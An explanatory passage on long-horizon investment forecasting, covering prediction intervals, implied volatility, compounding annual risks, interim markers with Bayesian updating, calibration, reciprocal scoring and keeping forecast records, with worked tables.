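Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, worked out when ranges based on past errors are reliable. The forecasting method can be poor, and it can include human judgment, because a poor method's large errors produce wide ranges. But the errors must come from real forecasts, because a model usually fits the data used to build it more closely than it predicts new data.

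The process must also be stable, meaning that its typical level and swings do not change over time, and the record must be long. Lee and Scholtes found that ranges for up to ten steps ahead were fairly reliable with more than about 120 observations. For yearly data, that means 120 years. Monthly data do not solve the problem, because a decade is then 120 steps ahead instead of ten. Kaack and colleagues had only about 30 data points per quantity and warned that the errors were unlikely to be stable.

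Ranges based on past errors also ignore current conditions. They can be right on average over many years but too wide in calm periods and too narrow in turbulent ones. An investor who knows that a company has just borrowed heavily should widen the range, even if past errors alone would not justify it.

The method works worst when the record contains no comparable shock. If the past errors come from years without a housing crash, the range won't allow for one. A longer record helps, and so does including other countries, as Anarkulova and colleagues did for shares. Neither can cover an event that has never happened, so the investor has to use judgment to assign it some probability.

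The shape of the errors matters too. In a master's thesis, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, Agovic (2026) applied Kaack and colleagues' methods to the same agency's forecasts for 1 to 24 months ahead. For volatile prices in particular, ranges taken directly from past errors generally did better than bell curves, which made extreme price spikes look too unlikely. The bell curve may have done better in the earlier study because 30 errors are too few to show their true shape, whereas Agovic had 20 years of monthly forecasts.

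An investor who forecasts 9% yearly growth for a company with $10 billion of revenue can set a range from the sales records that Mauboussin and colleagues collected. Among companies of that size, median growth was 3.2% a year after inflation, and about a quarter of the companies shrank. If growth rates follow a bell curve, those figures imply a standard deviation of about 4.7 percentage points and an 80% range of about six points either side. Around a forecast of 9%, the range is 3% to 15% a year, or revenue of about $13 billion to $40 billion after ten years.

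This treats the companies' records as the errors of a forecaster who always predicted average growth. A better forecaster would have only slightly smaller errors. If the correlation between forecasts and results is 0.2, the forecasts reduce the spread by only 2%. The upper tail needs more care, because the bell curve implies that about one company in 5,000 would grow by 20% a year or more after inflation, but in the records about one in 90 did.

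### Converting a ten-year range into yearly volatility

An investor can check a range for the market by calculating the yearly volatility it implies. An 80% range on a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide, and the standard deviation of an annualised return shrinks with the square root of the horizon. Reversing both steps gives

implied yearly volatility = (high end − low end) ÷ 2.56 × √T

where T is the horizon in years. For a ten-year range of 4% to 10% a year, this is 6 ÷ 2.56 × 3.16, or about 7.4%. Ben-David and colleagues divided by 2.65, a standard approximation, which would give 7.2%.

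The table uses a benchmark volatility of 16%, the figure from the earlier worked example. The last column assumes that the middle of the range is right.

| 80% range for the annualised ten-year return | Implied yearly volatility | How often it would contain the result at 16% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% to 10% | 7.4% | 45% |
| 3% to 11% | 9.9% | 57% |
| 2% to 12% | 12.3% | 68% |
| 0.5% to 13.5% | 16.0% | 80% |

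The range of 4% to 10% could be right only if good years followed bad ones so reliably that the variance per year over ten years was about 20% of the one-year variance. In the American record that Sias and colleagues used, it was about 55%, which would justify a range nearly ten points wide. Even over 30 years, Pastor and Stambaugh found that it was 28%.

The 16% benchmark is slightly too low for a ten-year forecast because it leaves out parameter uncertainty. Including the worked example's two percentage points raises the benchmark to about 17% and the range to about 14 points.

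A single company's shares need a much wider range. At a volatility of 40%, an 80% range for the annualised return over ten years is about 32 points wide. An investor whose range for a share is 5% to 15% a year is assuming a volatility of about 12%, less than that of the whole market.

The range should also agree with the stated chance of a gain. A range of 4% to 10% implies a more than 99% chance of a gain. If the investor expects 7% a year but puts the chance of a gain at 85%, the matching range is about −2% to 16%. An investor who gives both 85% and the narrow range has made contradictory forecasts and has to decide which to believe.

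### Events that could happen in any year

Volatility does not apply to a question such as whether a company will go bankrupt. For an event that can happen in any year, the calculation is

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

where f is the chance in each year. The formula multiplies together the chances of getting through each year without the event, then subtracts the result from one. With a risk of 1% a year, the chance is 9.6% over ten years and 63.4% over a century.

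| Chance each year | Chance within ten years | Result of simply adding the years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 20% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 100% |

Adding up the yearly risks works well when they are small but becomes badly wrong when they are larger. For small risks, using the one-year risk for the whole decade is a worse mistake than adding, because it makes a 9.6% chance look like 1%.

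The formula can also convert a ten-year probability into an annual one. An investor who is 80% sure that a company will remain the market leader throughout the next ten years is implying that it has only about a 2.2% chance of losing the lead each year. This annual figure may be easier to compare with how often leaders in the industry have lost their position.

Whether the formula applies depends on how the question is worded. In the worked example, shares have a 4.5% chance of losing more than 20% in any one year. If the years are independent, there is about a 37% chance that at least one year in ten is that bad. But the chance that the investor is down by more than 20% at the end of the decade is only 9%, because later gains can make up for a bad year, which usually doesn't happen with shares in a bankrupt company.

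### How political forecasters handled cumulative risk

Tetlock and colleagues collected forecasts of new nuclear powers and border changes, which show how people judge such risks without a formula. The researchers reminded the forecasters that the chance of an event could never fall as the period lengthened. On average, the forecasters raised their estimates by four percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by eight points between 10 and 25 years.

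To see whether the increases were large enough, the researchers used the compounding formula to calculate 10- and 25-year figures from each five-year forecast. For example, a forecaster who said 20%, 50% and 80% should have said 20%, 36% and 67%. The average gap between the forecasts and the formula was eight points, compared with ten points if the forecasters had simply added.

These averages probably make the forecasters look better than they were, because most of their answers were zero, which stays zero under either method. When people started at 10% or more, most of their later forecasts were below the compounded figure. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people stayed too close to their first answer.

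The forecasts of nuclear war in the 1997 survey show a similar pattern. The table shows the constant yearly risk that would produce each group's average forecast.

| Period | Nuclear specialists' forecast | Implied yearly risk | Other forecasters' forecast | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 0.5% | 13% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 0.5% | 18% | 0.8% |
| 50 years | 29% | 0.7% | 30% | 0.7% |
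| 100 years | 40% | 0.5% | 42% | 0.5% |

The specialists' forecasts roughly match a yearly risk of about 0.5%, compounded. The other forecasters' implied yearly risk falls by more than half as the period lengthens. They may have raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, or expected the danger to fade. The drop could also come from averaging the forecasts of people who disagree, even if each person compounded correctly.

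Tetlock and colleagues report that the nuclear specialists came closest to the compounding formula and were also more accurate than the others. This does not show that compounding made them more accurate, because the specialists also knew more about which countries had weapons programmes. A separate test found no clear link between expertise and how closely people followed the formula. A better test would teach the formula to randomly chosen forecasters and compare their accuracy with that of the rest.

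### When the yearly risk changes

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. If it changes, the investor can multiply each year's chance of avoiding the event, given that it has not happened yet, and subtract the result from 1. Suppose the risk that a new technology will replace a company's main product is 1% in the first year and rises by one percentage point each year. The chance of replacement within ten years is then about 43%, compared with 9.6% if the risk stayed at 1%.

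The risk can also be highest at the start. A company that has to repay a large debt next year might have a 10% chance of failing that year and a 1% chance in each later year. Its ten-year chance of failure is about 18%. Compounding the first year's 10% over all ten years would give 65%.

Compounding the average yearly rate also overstates the risk when the investor does not know the true rate. Suppose half of all young companies in an industry have a 2% chance of failing each year and the other half have a 20% chance, and the investor cannot tell them apart. The average is 11%, which compounds to a 69% chance of failing within ten years. But 18% of the safer companies and 89% of the riskier ones will fail in that time, or 54% overall. The riskier companies tend to fail early, so the survivors are safer on average than the original group.

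Something similar may have happened with borders. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the risk of a border change can rise or fall over time. They do not think this explains the forecasts for 1997 to 2022, but their counts suggest it might. Of the 40 borders and regions they asked about, four changed within five years and nine within 25. At a constant rate, about 16 would have changed within 25 years. These are small numbers, but forecasters who raised their estimates by less than the formula required may have been right to do so.

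Bad years can also come in clusters, as they did for American shares from 1930 to 1932. If they do, fewer than the 37% of decades calculated above will contain a year with a loss of more than 20%, but some will contain two or three such years.

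## Keeping score before ten years have passed

An investor who gives a company a 10% chance of reaching $93 billion of revenue by 2036 has to wait ten years to see whether it does. Feedback can come sooner from events in the meantime, practice on shorter questions, other people's forecasts and tests of the same method on earlier decades. Each of these measures something other than ten-year accuracy, so the investor needs to know how much to trust it.

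### Setting markers at one, three and five years

A marker is an earlier event that is more likely if the ten-year claim will come true than if it won't. Before learning whether the marker has occurred, the investor writes down how likely it is in each case.

A company growing steadily from $10 billion to $93 billion would have about $12.5 billion of revenue after one year, $19.5 billion after three and $30.5 billion after five. Growth is rarely that steady, so the investor might set the markers slightly lower. The probabilities below are illustrative.

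| Marker | Chance if the company will reach $93 billion | Chance if it won't |
|---|---|---|
| At least $12 billion in 2027 | 80% | 25% |
| At least $18 billion in 2029, after meeting the first marker | 80% | 30% |
| At least $28 billion in 2031, after meeting the first two | 85% | 35% |

Very few companies meet the ten-year claim, so the last column should be close to the base rate for each marker, but a little higher because this company is already growing fast. The later rows assume that the company has met the earlier markers. A company that grew quickly in its first year is more likely to be ahead after three years, whether or not it ever reaches $93 billion, so treating the markers as independent would count the same growth twice.

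Bayes' rule then gives the update:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If the company meets the first marker, the investor multiplies the odds by 80 ÷ 25, or 3.2, which gives 3.2 to 9, or 26%. If it misses, the investor multiplies the odds by 20 ÷ 75, or 0.27, and the chance falls to 3%. The table compares this investor with one who uses the same markers but started out 80% sure.

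| Result so far | Investor who started at 10% | Investor who started at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first marker | 3% | 52% |
| Met the first | 26% | 93% |
| Met the first, missed the second | 9% | 79% |
| Met the first two | 49% | 97% |
| Met the first two, missed the third | 18% | 89% |
| Met all three | 70% | 99% |

Markers correct an overconfident starting point only slowly. After missing the first marker, the second investor still thinks success is more likely than not, and someone who started at 99% would still be at 96%. Markers therefore can't replace starting from a base rate.

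The same numbers can be used to forecast whether the company will meet the first marker. The first investor's forecast is 30.5% (10% × 80% + 90% × 25%), and the second's is 69%. Their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.48 if the company misses the marker, and 0.48 and 0.10 if it meets it. An investor who sets markers for twenty companies will have twenty scores within a year, though a recession could make many of the companies miss together.

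Markers also make it easier to spot an investor who won't learn from bad results. Before the result is known, the average of the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal the starting probability. Here, a 30.5% chance of moving to 26% and a 69.5% chance of moving to 3% give an average of 10%. Investors therefore contradict themselves if they say that a good first year would make them surer but a bad one would not change their mind.

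Mellers and colleagues report that frequent updating was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy in their forecasting tournament. This doesn't show that updating more often makes people more accurate, because those who follow a subject closely probably update more often and also forecast better.

### Why yearly returns are poor markers

A marker is useful only if the two probabilities are far apart, and for the stock market they are not far apart. In the earlier worked example, the market rises in the first year in about 66% of the decades that end in a gain and 43% of those that end in a loss. A fall in the first year therefore lowers the chance of a ten-year gain from 82% to about 73%, and a rise lifts it to about 88%.

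Most of that change occurs because the first year is part of the decade. The first year's return is weak evidence of whether the investor assumed the right average return. If the investor is uncertain about the average by two percentage points, a return 20 points below expectations in one year should lower their estimate of the average by only 0.3 points. The investor could instead set benchmarks for the forecast's assumptions, such as growth in companies' earnings, but share prices can move differently from earnings for years.

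Good markers are also scarce in other fields. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) discuss forecasts of catastrophes that could threaten humanity's survival. They want to measure how much forecasters can learn about a long-range question from a short-range one, and accept that the information gains may be modest and reach only one to five years ahead.

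### Practice on short questions

Short-term questions give many results quickly, and an hour of training improves people's answers to them. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters in a geopolitical tournament to train or not, and to work alone or in online teams of about 15. The training taught people to look at comparable cases, average several estimates, use statistical models where they could, and watch for both overconfidence and excessive caution. Trainees also took a knowledge test, rated how sure they were of each answer, and saw how many they got right.

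| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, mainly by making them less confident. Overconfidence also fell within teams, but that reduction could be due to chance. The benefit of training lasted all year, and trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters' in each of the tournament's four years. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had used. Forecasts that used comparable cases were more accurate than the rest, which supports starting from base rates, although the forecasters chose when to use them.

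Forecasters in their second or third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, and those who rated themselves as more expert on a question were no more reliable. Everyone in the tournament received regular scores, so we can't tell from the experiment how much those scores contributed.

Warning people only about overconfidence can make them underconfident. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview with Nathan Labenz, Tetlock said the training covered both errors for this reason. An investor who responds to every miss by moving their probabilities towards 50% may become underconfident about things they know well.

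Short-range scores measure a lasting skill. Mellers and colleagues expected that if the superforecasters, the top 2% of each year's forecasters, had succeeded by luck, they would fall back towards the average, but they stayed accurate on hundreds of new questions. It is harder for an investor to know whether the skill extends to questions that take years to resolve.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) provides some evidence for horizons of up to about three years. In 2022, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends, and 38 of them now have answers. The superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing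 would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, as many ten-year investment questions do.

Using the whole group's median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median beat the no-change rule, though not clearly, and did not beat trend extrapolation.

The institute also compared people's short-range accuracy with how worried they were about risks up to 2100 and found almost no correlation. Short-range scores so far give no reason to prefer either side in a long-range dispute. Short-range skill could still be useful for long-range questions, because nobody yet knows whose views about 2100 are right. The next large group of questions will be resolved in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made.

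An investor can use short-term questions, such as what a company's sales will be next quarter, to learn what being 70% sure should feel like. But a good score on these questions is weak evidence that the investor's ten-year forecasts can be trusted.

### How finance chiefs learn from misses

The Duke survey shows what happens when investment forecasters do get results every year. Boutros and colleagues tracked individual finance chiefs across surveys a year apart. In 4,643 cases, they could see a person's 80% range for the S&P 500, the actual return and that person's next range.

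Executives whose 80% range had missed the actual return widened their next one by about two percentage points on average, from 12.3. This 16% increase still left their ranges much narrower than the historical range of 40.6 points. Across all the surveys from 2001 to 2017, only 31.5% of the 80% ranges contained the return, and from late 2011 onwards only 24% did.

Executives also responded less as their misses accumulated. They widened their range by three points after a first miss, but by the ninth they did not widen it at all. Those who had been most overprecise in their first four forecasts adjusted least, widening their ranges by only 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for the least overprecise.

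Boutros and colleagues explain this with a model of someone who updates by Bayes' rule but starts with a strong belief that the market moves little. This person treats a surprising year as a rare exception, and each further year strengthens the belief. The investor who starts at 80% in the marker example has much the same problem.

Executives also tended to correct the side on which they had just missed, mainly lowering the bottom of their range after a return below it and mainly raising the top after a return above it. That prepares them for a repeat of the last surprise but not for one in the other direction.

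After a success, the executives narrowed their ranges by about 5.6 points. Success may have made them overconfident, but many of the successful executives may instead have given an unusually wide range and then gone back to their normal width. Ranges that contained the return averaged 20.7 points wide, compared with 11.7 for those that missed. Deaves, Lüders and Schröder reported in *The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (2010) that stock market forecasters became more overconfident after successes.

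An investor can calculate the correction instead of relying on instinct. If the ranges are centred in roughly the right place and the errors follow a bell curve, the share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome shows how much wider they should have been.

| Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome | Multiply the width by |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.9 |
| 40% | 2.4 |
| 30% | 3.3 |

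For the executives' 31.5%, the multiplier is about 3.2. It widens their average one-year range from 14.3 points to 45, close to the historical 40.6. This calculation needs at least about 20 results. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have 14 or fewer successes in 20 about a fifth of the time, but 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time.

The correction has to come from forecasts with a similar horizon. Multiplying the executives' ten-year range of 9.4 points by 3.2, the correction for their one-year ranges, would give 30 points. That is more than twice the historical width, because their ten-year ranges were much less overprecise than their one-year ranges. Someone who widens every range based on yearly results may end up underconfident about the decade.

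### Scoring against other people's forecasts

A scorer can also grade forecasts straight away by comparing them with other people's forecasts instead of with the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewarding each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. The argument is that someone who expects the other group to work hard and be well informed can best predict its median by looking for the true answer.

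Karger and colleagues tested this on 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021, who answered ten questions about figures for the end of that month, including share prices, temperatures and Covid cases. For each question, participants gave a middle estimate and four other points, such as the value they thought the result had a 5% chance of falling below. The researchers offered $100 prizes to five people in each group and told each group a different rule for awarding them. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so a more negative number means a smaller error.

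| Rule for the prizes | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five points |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closest to a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the middle estimate, trying to match the panel worked as well as trying to match the truth, and both worked better than a lottery. The two groups competing on accuracy also spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

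Aiming at the panel was slightly worse for all five points together. This measure can't show whether anyone's range was too narrow, because it adds up the squared distance of each point from the outcome. In the researchers' illustration, someone forecasts a temperature with points at 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and it turns out to be 75. The squared distances add up to 1,125. Someone who absurdly put all five points at 80 would have scored 125, which is better. The experiment therefore measured accuracy but not overprecision.

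The test also covered less than a month, and it measured whether the promise of a score made people more careful, not whether the scores identify good forecasters. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that methods of this kind do this almost as well as scores against actual results, but usually need a large sample of other people's forecasts.

The main danger is that people make the same mistakes. Karger and colleagues assume in their theoretical model that each person's information may be wrong but is centred on the truth, so mistakes cancel out across the group. If everyone has read the same reports or relies on the same model of the economy, the mistakes add up instead.

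In 2022, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the squared gap for a hypothetical forecaster who said 40% and for one who copied the superforecasters.

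| Forecast | Scored against the superforecasters | Scored against the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| 2.3% | 0 | 0.95 |

Scoring against the panel would have given the much worse forecast a better score. The same could have happened with ten-year market returns. In 2014, a correct forecast of 11.5% a year for American shares would have been at least 3.8 percentage points away from the forecasts of all ten firms in Dimensional's comparison.

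Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that the method discourages people from using information that others lack, but argue that large teams will usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. But an investor's conviction about a company often rests on a private judgment, such as a view of its managers, that no team would reach independently.

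The remaining problems are laziness and cheating. If everyone expects the others to give the first figure from a quick search, they can all give that figure and score well. Forecasters can also agree on answers with friends on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputation, keeping teams anonymous and having outsiders judge the written reasons.

An investor working alone can use part of this idea by estimating what well-informed people would say about a claim before looking up their forecasts. If the investor says 50% and informed people say 5%, the investor should be able to explain the difference. The gap shows where to check the reasoning, but either side could be right.

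### Testing a method on earlier decades

An investor who uses a fixed rule can test it on the past instead of waiting. For example, the investor can apply the rule to the data available in 1980 and compare the resulting range with what had happened by 1990.

Lunsford and West (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, evaluated simple statistical models at horizons of 10 and 25 years. For quantities that tend to return to an average, a model in which each departure from the average fades at a steady rate was reasonably well calibrated. A random walk, which takes today's value as the forecast and widens the range as the horizon lengthens, was reasonably well calibrated for quantities that drift without returning.

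Testing a rule on past decades is the only substitute that measures performance over the full ten years. It also fits the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that simple rules are hard to beat. But it scores the rule and not the investor, who can't make a real forecast of 1990 from 1980 because they already know what happened. Investors who try many rules on the same few decades will find one that fits by luck. The investor can use a tested rule to set the starting range, then record every departure from it as a separate judgment.

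### Keeping the original forecast in writing

These scores mean little if the investor can quietly change the forecast. In the same interview, Tetlock recalled that in the 1980s neither American liberals nor conservatives expected the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to carry out such radical reforms. Afterwards, both sides explained the reforms in terms that fitted their existing views, and almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. An investor who hasn't written down a forecast can do the same when a company succeeds or fails for reasons they never considered.

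A record for the company in the marker example could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | December 2026 |
| Claim | Revenue of at least $93 billion in the financial year ending in 2036, from the annual report |
| Probability | 10% |
| 80% range for revenue | $13 billion to $93 billion |
| Reasons | Sales grew 40% last year; few companies of this size have grown 25% a year for a decade |
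| Markers | $12 billion in 2027, $18 billion in 2029, $28 billion in 2031, with the two probabilities for each |
| If another company buys it | Counts as a failure |

Comparing an investor's forecast range with the probability they give a claim can reveal a conflict. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance of a result above its top end, so an investor who gives the $93 billion claim a 10% chance must put the top end at $93 billion. The records of similar companies suggested a range around a forecast of 9% growth a year, with a top end of about $40 billion. An investor who finds $40 billion more believable should give the claim far less than a 10% chance.

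The reasons for a forecast matter because it can come true by luck. If the company reaches $93 billion by buying a large competitor, the investor scores well but learns little about how well they judged the company's own growth.

The investor can add new probabilities to the record but should never overwrite old ones. If the company is far behind in 2031 and the investor now expects it to reach $93 billion by 2039, that is a new forecast with its own probability, and the 2036 forecast stays open until its date. Otherwise, an investor could respond to bad news by moving their hopes to a later date, as optimists on the CAPS website did, and the original forecast would never count against them.

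The score should also include every year's probability, not just the last. Moore and colleagues scored the current forecast on each day a question was open, so forecasters couldn't erase months of misplaced certainty by changing their minds late. If an investor gives a claim an 80% probability for eight years and 5% for the last two, and the claim turns out false, the Brier score is 0.0025 for the final forecast but 0.51 when averaged over all ten years.
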